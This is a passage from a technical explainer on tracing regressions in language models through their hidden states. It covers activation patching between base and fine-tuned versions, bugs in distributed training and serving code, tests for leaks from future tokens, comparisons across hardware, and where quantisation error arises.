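| What the right answer needs | Restoring only A in the new version | Damaging only A in the old version |
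|---|---|---|
| Both heads | No recovery, because B is still damaged | Breaks the answer |
| Either head | Full recovery | No effect, because B still works |

An engineer would miss both heads in the first case by only restoring states, and in the second case by only breaking them. Patching suspected heads together as well as separately helps in both cases.

### From the whole stream to one component

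Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the whole stream and then moving to smaller parts. Once the search has narrowed to layers 21 to 24, the engineer can replace only what one block at a time writes to the stream. Four layers have eight blocks, so this takes eight tests. If the attention block of layer 22 stands out, testing each of its 32 heads takes another 32. Testing every head and MLP in a 32-layer model with 32 heads per layer would take 1,056 tests.

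A component can pass this test without being faulty. In the three-coordinate example, a head wrote 1 instead of 2, an MLP copied the wrong number into coordinate 3, and a later head erased the original. Restoring the first head's write recovers 100% of the logit difference. Restoring the MLP's write does too, because the old version's MLP had received the right number, even though the new version's MLP copied its input correctly. Restoring the later head's write recovers none of it.

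Changing a component's weights while keeping its input fixed shows whether the component or its input is at fault. The old MLP, run on the new version's stream, would copy the same wrong 1, so the MLP isn't the cause. *Weight Patching* (2026) draws this distinction between the place where information takes effect during a run, which activation patching finds, and the weights that are its source. Another way to tell a bad component from bad input is to keep the weights and replace the module's inputs with trusted ones, as TTrace can do for code faults.

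Path patching narrows the search further by letting a patch reach only one later component. If restoring head A helps, path patching can show whether A affects the output directly or through head B.

Engineers can also patch only some directions of a hidden state. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that patching a fine-tuned model's coordinates in the "Fourier plane", the structure under study, into the base model at layer 18 raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Patching a small set of directions along which the two models' states differed most raised it to 73.0%.

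### Patching between base and fine-tuned models

Prakash and colleagues studied an improvement, which can be traced in the same way as a regression, with the versions reversed. They gave Llama 7B descriptions of seven boxes and asked what one of them contained. The base model answered correctly 66% of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic did so 82% of the time. In the base model, 72 attention heads accounted for all of the accuracy. The same heads alone preserved at least 88% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. Patching the fine-tuned models' outputs for these heads into the base model improved its answers, mainly by providing better information about the position of the right object. Fine-tuning had mostly strengthened an existing mechanism, although the fine-tuned models also used additional heads.

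Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, swept over layers and positions in both directions. One task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The OLMo 2 7B base model did this poorly, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example dialogues, largely fixed it. Laubrock scored the models by $d'$, which is 0 when a model can't tell true from false and negative when it tends to rank them the wrong way round. On 100 pairs of statements, the base model scored 0.34 and the fine-tuned one 3.09. Patching the fine-tuned model's states into the base model transferred these shares of the difference:

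| After layer | Tokens of the statement | Tokens after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

The improvement appears first at the statement, then moves to the tokens that follow it, where the model prepares its answer. The shares in a row can add up to more than 100% because both places can hold the same information. In a second model, Apertus 1.5 8B, the statement's states never transferred more than 23% of the improvement, while the states of the tokens after it transferred 96% by layer 10. Two models can therefore gain, and presumably lose, the same ability at different places.

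Laubrock also found a real regression. On German textbook summaries, the Apertus base model could weakly distinguish human from AI writing, with a $d'$ of 0.43. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to −0.04. After layer 16, giving the fine-tuned model the base model's states for the summary left $d'$ at −0.11, while giving it the base model's states for the tokens after the summary, which contained the question, restored it to 0.41. The reverse patch took the base model from 0.43 to −0.42. In the lower half of the network, the summary's states carried part of the loss, which testing only layer 16 would have missed. Laubrock cautions that a patch shows where the difference is at a given layer, not which computation produced it.

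A change in late layers may also depend on changes in earlier ones. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested this by running all four combinations of lower and upper layers from a base model and its fine-tuned version. For OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on maths, switching to the fine-tuned upper layers raised the logit difference on maths prompts by 3.43 with the base model's lower layers and by 3.28 with the fine-tuned ones, so the effect of the upper layers depended little on the earlier changes. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the same switch added 0.76 logits with the base model's lower layers and 2.44 with the instruction-tuned ones. If a regression in an instruction-tuned model like these seems to come from the upper layers, putting the old upper layers back may not repair it, because they would receive states they weren't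 trained on.

### When patching misleads

The two versions need streams of the same width, matching layers and matching axes, and the prompt must have the same tokens in the same positions. A simple test of the software is to patch a model's own states back into itself. Zhou did this and got the model's normal logits exactly. Zhou also checked for mismatched axes by using half of the prompts to fit a rotation that aligned each pair of models. On the other half, the average dependence of the upper layers on the lower ones was 1.609 logits before alignment and 1.615 after, so mismatched axes didn't explain the result.

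A patched run can contain combinations of states that neither version would produce. Laubrock joined only the first layer of the fine-tuned Apertus to the base model's other layers and got a $d'$ of 0.73 on the textbook summaries, above both the base model's 0.43 and the fine-tuned model's −0.04. Joining the first eight fine-tuned layers gave −0.50, below both. On a control task about facts, which both models handled well, the combined models scored close to the originals. Laubrock notes that this doesn't rule out an artefact, because small disturbances matter more on a task where the models are near chance. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that patching selected directions can also point to the wrong place, because it can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

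Self-repair can hide a component's importance. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer compensated. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the study found that this restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a head that contributes 2 logits could seem to contribute only 0.6 when an engineer inserts its damaged output into the old version. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured single heads in Pythia 1B on a million tokens and found imperfect self-repair for many heads in later layers. This happened even in the last layer, where no later blocks can compensate, perhaps because the final normalisation rescales the output. An engineer can detect the compensation by comparing a head's direct contribution to the logits with the effect of patching it.

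The choice of metric also affects which layers look important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the relative effect of patching MLP outputs at the last token of a prompt's subject was 4.33 by probability but only 1.22 by logit difference. Probability exaggerates changes near a tie. With only two possible tokens, raising $D$ from −1 to 1 raises the right token's probability by 46 percentage points, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 4 points. Accuracy is cruder still, because it doesn't change unless the patch changes the top answer.

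Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but it can improve even when a patch only damages the model. In the Norwegian example, a patch that broke the model and made all logits equal would raise $D$ from −1 to 0, a recovered fraction of 25%. Checking the two logits separately and reading the text the patched model produces would reveal the damage.

Results can also depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) applied causal tracing, a form of patching that corrupts the input with noise, to three sentences placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris. In GPT-2 XL, it identified layer 16 for one wording, layer 12 for another and layer 20 for the third. These were a few hand-picked prompts, but the variation is reason enough to repeat a sweep on many failed inputs, in several wordings, before attributing the regression to a layer.

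## Finding faults in the code when the weights have not changed

When only the code changes, any difference beyond rounding error is a fault, and it begins at the first layer where the two versions' states differ by more than that. It is hard to get comparable states from two programs that organise the same computation differently. Sometimes engineers also have no trusted program to compare against, so they have to test for a property that every correct program has.

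A bug's symptoms alone are a poor guide to its cause. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) covers 308 resolved bugs in three programs that spread large models over many GPUs. The three most common symptoms were crashes, failed builds, and wrong results from a program that otherwise ran normally. Nearly every type of mistake could produce any of the common symptoms.

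### Comparing distributed training with a trusted program

Developers usually check a new training program by running it alongside a trusted one and comparing the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text. According to *TTrace*, they typically treat a gap of a few percentage points as a sign of a bug. With one bug in the paper, a 3% gap took more than 4,000 training steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to appear. The TTrace tool found the same bug in 54 seconds by comparing the internal values from a single step.

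The bug appeared when the program split the embedding table across several GPUs. Each GPU then holds the embeddings for only part of the vocabulary and uses a mask to ignore tokens that belong to the other GPUs. The mask was wrong, so the program selected the wrong embeddings.

The tool has to match values from the trusted program, which runs on one device, with values from the program under test, which are spread over many. The program under test may also number its layers differently. For example, if each group of GPUs holds four layers and counts them from 0, layer 0 of the second group is layer 4 of the model. The tool therefore labels every recorded array with the training step, the batch, the kind of value, and the module's name with its layer number in the full model. It then pairs arrays that have the same label.

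A GPU may hold only a slice of an array. Engineers write short annotations giving the dimension along which the program splits each module's values. The tool uses these to join the slices and checks for gaps and overlaps. If GPUs that should hold identical copies of a value hold different ones, the tool reports a conflict before comparing anything with the trusted program. This catches some synchronisation failures between GPUs.

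Both programs have to start from the same weights and receive the same input. When the tool needs random numbers, it derives the random seed from the array's label, so both programs work with the same full array however it is split across GPUs.

**Setting the thresholds.** The tool measures the relative error of each pair of arrays. To find out how much error to expect, it runs the trusted program twice, the second time with a random change to the input about as large as one rounding error. If $\hat F_\ell(X)$ is the output of the first $\ell$ layers on input $X$, the expected error at layer $\ell$ is roughly

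$$e_\ell = \frac{\lVert \hat F_\ell(X + \Delta X) - \hat F_\ell(X) \rVert}{\lVert \hat F_\ell(X) \rVert}, \qquad \frac{\lVert \Delta X \rVert}{\lVert X \rVert} \approx \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the relative rounding error of the number format. An error far above $e_\ell$ in the new program suggests a bug. This gives each module its own threshold without requiring a collection of clean runs.

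The method relies on layers being smooth, meaning that a small change in a layer's input causes a change of about the same size in its output. *TTrace* proves that randomly initialised transformer layers are very likely to have this property. Under some further assumptions, the expected relative error after $L$ layers grows in proportion to $L\varepsilon$. Zhu and colleagues found exponential growth, but they measured absolute error, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A trained model could also amplify rounding error more than a newly initialised one, so it's safer to measure the thresholds on the weights under test.

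In BF16, the two bugs the paper plots caused errors of about $100\varepsilon$, while the errors of a correct distributed program stayed near $\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ is a little under 1% in BF16, errors of $100\varepsilon$ are about as large as the correct values. A bug that caused smaller errors would be harder to distinguish from rounding error.

**Overwriting the inputs.** A wrong embedding gives every later layer the wrong input, so the first comparison may flag almost every module. The tool then runs both programs again, replacing each module's input with the same generated values in both. This stops errors, including accumulated rounding error, from passing from one module to the next. Outputs will then differ only for modules that compute something different, which for this bug is the embedding module.

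This test resembles activation patching, but the inserted values don't have to come from a real run, because the two modules should give the same output for any input. It also distinguishes a faulty module from a working one that received bad input, so the MLP in the earlier three-coordinate example would pass.

Comparing only the last layer could have missed this fault. The wrong embeddings caused a large error in the first few layers, but the later layers, which were correct, reduced it.

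### The bugs in Megatron-LM

The tool's developers collected 11 known bugs from the public records of Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's program for training large models, and a related NVIDIA library. They reproduced each bug with the old code, and the tool detected all of them. They then tested the latest releases with many combinations of ways to split the work and found three new bugs. NVIDIA confirmed all three and had fixed two by the time of the paper.

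The 14 bugs have the following effects:

| Effect | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong forward pass and gradients | 2 | Wrong mask for the split embedding table |
| Wrong gradients | 8 | GPUs don't synchronise the normalisation weights |
| Wrong or missing weight update | 2 | The program fails to update the weights |
| Wrong loss | 1 | Conversion to 8-bit numbers supplies the wrong array |
| Wrong model | 1 | The program divides the layers wrongly between GPUs |

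Training uses gradients to decide how to adjust each weight. It computes them in a backward pass, after the forward pass that produces the hidden states. A check of the residual stream on the first training step would therefore probably miss the ten bugs that affect only gradients or weight updates. The hidden states would go wrong later, once those errors had changed the weights, and the cause would then be harder to find. The tool catches these bugs because it also records the gradients and the updated weights.

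The comparison needs a trusted program that can run the model on a single device. For a very large model, developers can test a smaller version with the same code, though it may not trigger every bug. They can also move some of the data to the computer's main memory, or let the trusted program split the work across devices using methods they have already checked. The tool supports only Megatron-LM and its companion library, and a clean result applies only to the configuration tested.

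### Matching programs with different components

*TTrace* assumes that corresponding modules have the same names. Programs that serve models to users often break this assumption by merging modules to save time. For example, the serving program vLLM computes queries, keys and values with one combined matrix, while Hugging Face's Transformers library uses three. Modules with the same name can also do different things. vLLM and Transformers both have a module called RotaryEmbedding, but in one it calculates the rotations that represent word order and in the other it applies them to the queries and keys.

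Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, used a language model to match the components by reading their source code. The language model also writes the code that puts their outputs into the same shape. To allow for rounding, their system computes an error ratio for each component:

$$R = \frac{\lVert X_{\text{new}} - Y_{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\lVert X_{\text{ref}} - Y_{\text{ref}} \rVert + \epsilon}$$

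Here $X_{\text{new}}$ and $X_{\text{ref}}$ are the low-precision outputs of the new and trusted programs, $Y_{\text{ref}}$ is the trusted program's full-precision output, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose low precision alone moves the trusted output by 0.02. If the new program's output is 0.03 from the full-precision value, the ratio is 1.5, which is probably harmless. If the new program's output is 0.4 away, the ratio is 20.

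The system locates the fault at the earliest component after which the ratio stays high. Its first diagnosis was right for 80% of a set of real faults in serving programs. Requiring the ratio to stay high avoids false alarms from isolated spikes, but the system could miss an error that later layers absorb, as they did with the wrong embeddings in Megatron-LM.

### Testing a property instead of a reference

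A comparison can't find a fault that both programs share. A property test can, because it checks one program against a rule that every correct program must follow. For a model that generates text from left to right, one such rule is that the hidden state at each position may depend only on the tokens up to that position. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, call this prefix invariance. If two sequences $x$ and $x'$ have the same first $t$ tokens, then

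$$h_\ell(x)_i = h_\ell(x')_i \quad \text{for every layer } \ell \text{ and every position } i \le t.$$

Breaking this rule can make a model look better. During training and in many benchmarks, the program processes a whole text at once, so a leak gives the model access to the tokens it is supposed to predict, and its loss falls. The advantage disappears when the model generates its own text, because the later tokens don't exist yet. Such a regression could therefore pass an output check that flags only worse scores.

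Kim and colleagues' test changes the last token and looks for effects on earlier positions:

1. Generate a random sequence of $T$ tokens. Make a copy and replace its last token with a different one.
2. Turn off caching, run the model on both sequences, and record the hidden states after every layer.
3. For each layer, calculate the largest difference at any position except the last:

$$\Delta_\ell = \max_{i < T} \left| h_\ell(x)_i - h_\ell(x')_i \right|$$

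4. Find the first layer where $\Delta_\ell$ exceeds a small threshold, such as $10^{-6}$. The leak begins there. If no layer exceeds the threshold, the model passes.

The comparison excludes the last position because its state is supposed to change. Caching has to be off because it could make the two runs execute different code.

In a correct program, the difference is usually exactly zero. Both sequences have the same length, so the program does the same arithmetic in the same order at the earlier positions. Kim and colleagues confirmed that the states were identical bit for bit in four models. The test therefore requires little work to estimate baseline noise. It also needs no labels or training data, and on a model with 135 million parameters it took less than a second on an ordinary processor.

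### How the layer test compares with simpler tests

Kim and colleagues compared their test with others by putting faults into four models. They used eight kinds of leak, such as shifting a layer's output one position earlier or adding its average over the whole sequence to every position. They inserted each kind at an early, a middle and a late layer of each model, which made 96 faults in total. They counted a fault as located if the test identified the exact layer.

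| Test | Model runs | Detected | Located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the last token, compare every layer | 2 forward | 96 | 96 |
| Change the last token, compare only the logits | 2 forward | 96 | 0 |
| Try several last tokens, compare only the logits | 4 forward | 96 | 0 |
| Look for gradients from later positions | 1 forward, 1 backward | 96 | 96 |
| Shuffle the second half, compare the loss on the first | 2 forward | 71 | 0 |
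| Inspect the attention masks | none | 0 | 0 |

The logits were as good as the hidden states for detecting leaks, so an engineer who only wants to know whether the code leaks can compare the logits without recording hidden states. Hidden states are useful for finding the layer responsible.

The gradient test was equally good at both. It checks whether the predictions at earlier positions respond to small changes in the states at later ones. But it needs more memory, and it doesn't work with operations that have no gradient, including some used for compressed weights. A zero gradient also doesn't prove there is no leak, since a non-linear function can be flat at one point and steep elsewhere.

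Inspecting attention masks, which set which positions each head ignores, could not have found any of the faults. Kim and colleagues inserted them all after the attention step, in the layers' outputs, so the masks were still correct. The score of zero is therefore weaker evidence against inspecting masks than it looks, but it does show that a model with correct masks can still be faulty. This matters for hybrid models, where masks govern only some of the layers, and for models that have no attention masks.

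The shuffling test failed for a different reason. Of the 25 faults it missed, 24 leaked information from only one token ahead, and the positions it scored were too far from the shuffled half for such a leak to reach them.

Kim and colleagues also compared cached and uncached runs on one of the models. The comparison detected all 24 faults but raised a false alarm on the correct model, where rounding produced a difference of 0.000185, above the threshold of 0.0001.

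Across a larger set of eight models, the layer test located all 192 inserted faults. These faults were strong leaks, typically about as large as the layer's normal output. In a separate test on the smallest attention model, it still identified the right layer when the leak was about a million times weaker. It detected even weaker leaks but placed them in a later layer, because the difference crossed the threshold only after other layers had amplified it. In LFM2 1.2B, this happened even with leaks at a tenth of full strength, and the test identified layer 11 when the fault was in layer 8. Engineers should therefore also examine a few layers below the one the test identifies. Lowering the threshold can help, since a correct model's difference is normally zero.

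### Positive controls

Three models from the Falcon-H1 family passed the test with a difference of exactly zero at every layer. Kim and colleagues then inserted their 24 standard faults into each, and the test detected none of them. The models produced identical logits for different input sequences, so changing the last token could never have had an effect.

The failure was easy to miss because the logits varied from position to position and had plausible values. The software had warned about missing and incompatible components when the models loaded, but Kim and colleagues didn't establish whether these caused the failure or whether the Falcon-H1 code itself was correct.

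They adopted a new rule that a clean result counts only if the test also passes a positive control by detecting a fault deliberately inserted into the same loaded copy of the model. Testing another copy isn't enough, because the problem may arise during loading.

Comparisons between two versions need positive controls too. If a bug in the recording software saved the old version's states twice, the difference would be zero at every layer, however badly the new version was broken. An engineer can check for this by multiplying one block's output by 1.01 in the new version and confirming that the comparison flags that block. The inserted fault should be about the size of the smallest real fault the engineer needs to catch. A much larger one would show that the recorder works, but not how small a fault the comparison can detect.

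A positive control can also fail when the model is fine. Some models return their layers' outputs in a form that Kim and colleagues' software couldn't alter, so the inserted faults had no effect. The team treated the clean results for those models as provisional.

### Sequences that are too short

The survey of eight models used sequences of only 48 tokens, and Kim and colleagues later realised that this could hide a class of faults. Many hybrid models contain state-space layers, for which the software saves time by splitting a long sequence into chunks, processing them in parallel, and then passing a summary of each chunk to later ones. Chunks are 256 tokens long in Zamba2 and 128 in Nemotron-H. A sequence of 48 tokens fits into one chunk, so the code that connects the chunks has no summary to pass on.

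The researchers first read the code. The Transformers library contained six implementations of this calculation, and two of them, for Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, differed from the original. The calculation uses a table of weights $D_{ij}$, where $i$ is the chunk that receives information and $j$ is the chunk that supplies it. The entries with $j > i$ are zero, which stops information from flowing backwards. The correct code adds across each row of the table, so that a chunk receives summaries only from permitted chunks:

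$$s_i = \sum_{j \le i} D_{ij}\, c_j$$

where $c_j$ is the summary of chunk $j$. The faulty code adds down the columns, over $i$ instead of $j$. The zeros then no longer block the right entries, and the state that a chunk receives can depend on its own later tokens or on later chunks.

Running the models confirmed the prediction. In Nemotron-H 8B, changing the last token had no effect on earlier positions in sequences of 64, 127 or 128 tokens. With 192 tokens, it changed earlier positions by up to 0.74. The effect first appeared in layer 17, the first state-space layer where the leak could cross the boundary between chunks. In Zamba2 1.2B, changing one token at position 400 of a 512-token sequence changed the logits from position 256 onward. The first chunk was unaffected because the code always gives it an empty summary.

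A sequence only one token longer than the chunk is still too short to reveal the leak. Zamba2 passed with 257 tokens because the changed token was the only one in the second chunk, so the leak had no earlier token there to reach. Models with sliding-window attention, in which each token can see only a limited number of earlier ones, need sequences longer than the window for the same reason.

Replacing the faulty lines with the original calculation reduced the difference to exactly zero in both models. Zamba2 also showed the fault with random weights, so training didn't cause it. The faulty lines are identical in the two implementations, which suggests that one was copied from the other or from a common source. The finding therefore counts as a single mistake and can't show how common such faults are.

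The fault is only in the plain PyTorch version of the calculation, which Transformers uses when faster, specialised GPU routines aren't installed, as on any computer without a GPU. Kim and colleagues couldn't install those routines, so they didn't test them. A researcher evaluating Nemotron-H on a CPU would encounter a fault that a company serving the same weights with the faster routines may never see.

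This case also shows the danger of trusting a reference too readily. Transformers is the reference library that Gu and colleagues use in their examples. If an engineer compared a correct GPU routine with the faulty PyTorch code, the states would differ at the right layer, but the engineer would probably blame the new routine. Testing both for prefix invariance would show which one was wrong. But the test detects only leaks from later tokens, so it would miss the embedding bug in Megatron-LM, where the program looked up the wrong vector.

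Two other hybrid models, from the Granite and Jamba families, had differences of about 0.00001. To test whether these were leaks, the researchers added noise of increasing strength to one token's embedding. In Zamba2, strengthening the noise 10,000-fold increased the effect on earlier positions about 300-fold. In the other two models, the effect never rose above 0.00002, so the researchers attributed it to rounding. In Granite, this may happen because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Changing one token can alter how many tokens each expert processes together, which can change the order of additions for the other tokens.

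### Comparing the same weights on different hardware

Moving a model to another type of chip can change its hidden states even if the code is correct. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this change in *VeriLLM*, while designing a network in which strangers run models on their own computers. To catch anyone who secretly uses a cheaper version of the model, their method has to distinguish ordinary hardware differences from a real change to the model.

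They ran Qwen2.5 7B on an Apple M4 and an NVIDIA RTX 5090 and compared the parts of each stored number. A computer stores a number as a sign, an exponent (the power of two) and a mantissa (the digits). The table shows their four limits applied to 1,024 values from a hidden state. The last column compares compressed weights on the NVIDIA chip with the original weights on the Apple one, so it also includes the hardware difference.

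| Measure | Limit | Same weights | Compressed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values whose exponents differ | below 5% | 3% | 17% |
| Of those, mantissas far apart | above 75% | 77% | 58% |
| Of the rest, mantissas close together | above 80% | 81% | 24% |
| Average difference | within ±0.01 | 0.003 | −0.019 |

The reason for the second limit is that a rounding error can move a value from 1.99 to 2.01, which changes the exponent and takes the mantissa from nearly its highest value to nearly its lowest. When the exponents differ, mantissas that are far apart are therefore a sign that the value changed very little.

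The same weights pass all four limits, two of them narrowly, and the compressed weights fail all four. The test is less reliable with a smaller sample. In a sample of 64 values from the same weights, the second and third figures were 67% and 79%, so a correct run would have failed.

In a larger evaluation, Wang and colleagues detected 99.85% of dishonest runs and wrongly flagged 1.9% of honest ones. The dishonest runs included participants who skipped the calculation, which should be easier to detect than compression. At that false-alarm rate, about two in every 100 clean comparisons would raise an alarm, so a single failure isn't enough reason to reject a new chip.

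Their network can also narrow down where a fault is. Each computer holds only some of the layers, and the computer checking its work starts from the recorded input to those layers, so an error in one group of layers can't make the next group look faulty. Overwriting inputs in *TTrace* has the same effect.

When an engineer moves a model to new hardware, this comparison could reveal that the new software has silently switched to compressed weights. It is much less suited to finding a small coding mistake, because Wang and colleagues' limits have to allow for differences between chips, and any fault that changes the states by less than those limits would pass. They also reported hardware measurements for only one model. Running the old and new code on the same chip first removes the hardware difference and allows much tighter limits.

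## Finding where a compressed model goes wrong

Quantisation, the usual way to compress a model, rounds each weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. The software then stores a small whole number for each weight, plus a step size that a group of weights shares. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*, give the general rule. In its simplest form, a weight $w$ becomes

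$$\hat w = s \cdot \mathrm{clamp}\big(\mathrm{round}(w/s),\; -2^{b-1},\; 2^{b-1}-1\big)$$

where $s$ is the step size, $b$ is the number of bits, and clamp limits the result to the allowed range. With 4 bits and a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Four bits allow 16 values, 3 bits allow 8 and 2 bits allow only 4. Covering the same range therefore takes steps about twice as wide at 3 bits as at 4, and five times as wide at 2.

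Since rounding changes every layer, finding the harmful ones means separating the error each layer adds from the error it receives.

### New error and inherited error

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, make this separation by combining the original and compressed versions of a layer with the original and compressed inputs. Let $F$ be the original layer, including its addition to the stream, and $\hat F$ the compressed one. Let $h$ be the state that enters the layer in the original model and $\hat h$ the one that enters it in the compressed model. Then

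$$\hat F(\hat h) - F(h) = \underbrace{F(\hat h) - F(h)}_{\text{inherited error}} + \underbrace{\hat F(h) - F(h)}_{\text{new error}} + \text{interaction}$$

For example, suppose a layer multiplies a single number by 1.5, and compression changes this to 1.4. The layer's input is 10 in the original model, but earlier errors have raised it to 10.2 in the compressed model. The inherited error is (1.5 × 10.2) − (1.5 × 10) = 0.3, and the new error is (1.4 × 10) − (1.5 × 10) = −1. The compressed model's actual output is 1.4 × 10.2 = 14.28, so the total error is 14.28 − 15 = −0.72. The inherited and new errors add up to −0.7, and the remaining −0.02 is the interaction between them.

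To follow the error through the model, let $R_\ell$ be the squared length of the error after layer $\ell$ divided by the squared length of the original state, with both summed over all tokens. This is the square of the relative error. Zhou and colleagues approximate its growth by

$$R_\ell \approx G_\ell R_{\ell-1} + Q_\ell$$

where $Q_\ell$ is the new error, measured in the same way, and the gain $G_\ell$ is the factor by which the original layer multiplies the inherited error. Starting from $R_0 = 0$ and applying this to all $L$ layers gives

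$$R_L \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} Q_\ell \prod_{m=\ell+1}^{L} G_m$$

Suppose each of 32 layers adds a new error of 0.001. The total depends heavily on the gain:

| Effect of each layer on inherited error | Final $R$ | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces it by 10% | 0.0097 | 10% |
| Passes it on unchanged | 0.032 | 18% |
| Amplifies it by 10% | 0.20 | 45% |

With 10% amplification, the first eight layers account for 56% of the final error, although they introduce only a quarter of the new error.

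The approximation leaves out the interaction and any overlap between the two kinds of error. In the single-number example, it gives 0.0048 instead of the true 0.0023, because the new error partly cancels the inherited one. The stream also usually grows with depth, so an error that stays the same size becomes smaller relative to it, and the gain can be below 1 even if the layer hasn't corrected anything.

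Zhou and colleagues measured these quantities in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all compressed to 3 bits. Inherited error made up most of the total at every depth, and new error was noticeable mainly in the early layers. In the middle layers, the smaller models kept amplifying the error, while the larger ones mostly passed it on or slightly reduced it. A large error after layer 25 is therefore only weak evidence that layer 25 caused it, and $Q_{25}$ is the better quantity to check.

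The approximation closely reproduced the total error at most layers, so the omitted terms were usually small. It can't predict the error in advance, however, because measuring the gains requires the compressed model's hidden states. *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* (2024) describes a simpler experiment on OPT 2.7B, which compressed one layer at a time and left the others uncompressed. The relative error stayed about the same through the later layers, as it would with a gain near 1.

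The new error also depends on the text. If compression changes a row of weights from (3, 4) to (3, 4.5), an input of (1, 0) still gives 3, but an input of (0, 1) gives 4.5 instead of 4. Zhou and colleagues found that the same rounding errors distorted hidden states more on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, than on Wikipedia text or a common-sense test. The maths inputs pointed more strongly in the directions that rounding had changed. A trace recorded only on Wikipedia text could therefore miss the layers that matter for maths.

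### Internal noise and benchmark scores

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether this internal error tracks how compression affects a model's abilities. They made 76 compressed versions of ten models from five families, using four methods and 8, 4, 3 or 2 bits, and ran 11 benchmarks. They scored each version by the share of the original model's advantage over guessing that it kept. On a four-choice test, where guessing gets 25%, a version that scores 61% when the original scored 70% has kept (61 − 25)/(70 − 25), or 80%.

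The number of bits alone was a poor guide to the damage, as these results for Llama 3 8B show:

| Method | Retained at 4 bits | Retained at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 91.6% | 39.3% |
| GPTQ (adjusts other weights to offset each rounding error) | 93.6% | 67.5% |
| AWQ (protects weights that multiply large inputs) | 90.3% | 73.4% |
| SpQR (keeps the most sensitive weights in more bits) | 98.1% | 88.5% |

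Model size also affected how much the models retained. With GPTQ at 3 bits, the smallest Qwen3 model retained 31% and the largest 88%. At 2 bits, none retained more than 8.4%.

For each pair of versions that differed in only one respect, the researchers checked whether the version with the higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) also retained more, which guessing would get right half the time. They left out pairs whose scores were within one point of each other.

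| What differs | How they summarised SNR | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bits | Any of the five summaries | 98.3% |
| Compression method | Any of the five summaries | 86.8–89.4% |
| Model size | Typical coordinates of the stream | 87.7–89.2% |
| Model size | The best-preserved coordinates | 67.7% |
| Model size | One ratio for the whole model | 47.7% |

A single signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) across all coordinates probably fails because massive activations dominate it and hide errors in the other coordinates. A better check would be to calculate the SNR for each coordinate and take the median.

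Choosing the version with more bits would probably order the pairs about as well without any hidden states, which makes the 98.3% less impressive. Similarly, the larger Qwen3 model had the higher overall score in every pair at both 4 and 3 bits. The comparison of methods is more informative because it can't be decided by bit width or model size. SNR picked the wrong method in more than one in ten of those pairs, and running the benchmarks would show directly which method is better.

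### Degraded signals and collapsed computation

Hidden states may be more useful for showing the kind of damage. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, argue that compressed models fail in two ways. In signal degradation, the model still computes the answer roughly as normal, but accumulated error weakens the signal. In computation collapse, the layers no longer work properly even when they receive good input.

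They tested factual recall with prompts such as "The capital of France is", mainly on Llama 3.1 8B with GPTQ. The 4-bit version failed to recall 2,116 (27%) of the 7,777 facts that the original recalled. Its score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell by only two points, from 63.4% to 61.4%, so checking only that benchmark would have given little warning. The 2-bit version recalled almost nothing.

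The researchers decoded the intermediate states with the logit lens and also patched the original model's states into the compressed ones. The two versions gave very different results:

| Test | 4 bits, on facts it failed | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the right answer in the output | Usually still near the top | Typically in the thousands |
| Logit lens | The answer appears in the middle to late layers, but weakly | The answer has almost no probability at any layer |
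| Restoring early states at the subject's last token | Makes the right answer much more likely | Has little effect |
| Cosine similarity of MLP writes to the original's | About 0.8 | Near 0 |

Patching is stronger evidence here than the lens, which can miss information the model still contains. Given a good early state, the 4-bit layers could produce the right answer, but the 2-bit layers couldn't.

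Zhou and colleagues then compressed the model from the bottom up, leaving the remaining layers in full precision. On facts that the 4-bit model still recalled, compressing only the first layer to 2 bits reduced accuracy from 100% to 65%. Compressing the first two reduced it to 42%, and the first six to 2.5%. They also tried the reverse, keeping the lower layers at higher precision and compressing the layers above them to 2 bits. The states stayed close to those of the original model until they reached the first 2-bit layers, then quickly diverged. Replacing one bad layer therefore wouldn't fix the 2-bit model.

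At 4 bits, the bottom-up test showed that Llama and Mistral lost much of their accuracy in the first few layers, while Qwen3 and Gemma 2 lost it gradually. The researchers therefore kept the first two layers of Llama and Mistral at 8 bits, which raised the average to 4.25 bits per weight. In Qwen3 and Gemma 2, they protected the weights they judged most vulnerable, wherever these were. They then added a second repair, which found the layer with the most confident lens prediction and amplified its logits.

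| Model | Facts recovered by protecting weights | After also amplifying logits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.9% | 75.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 40.2% | 79.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.9% | 64.1% |

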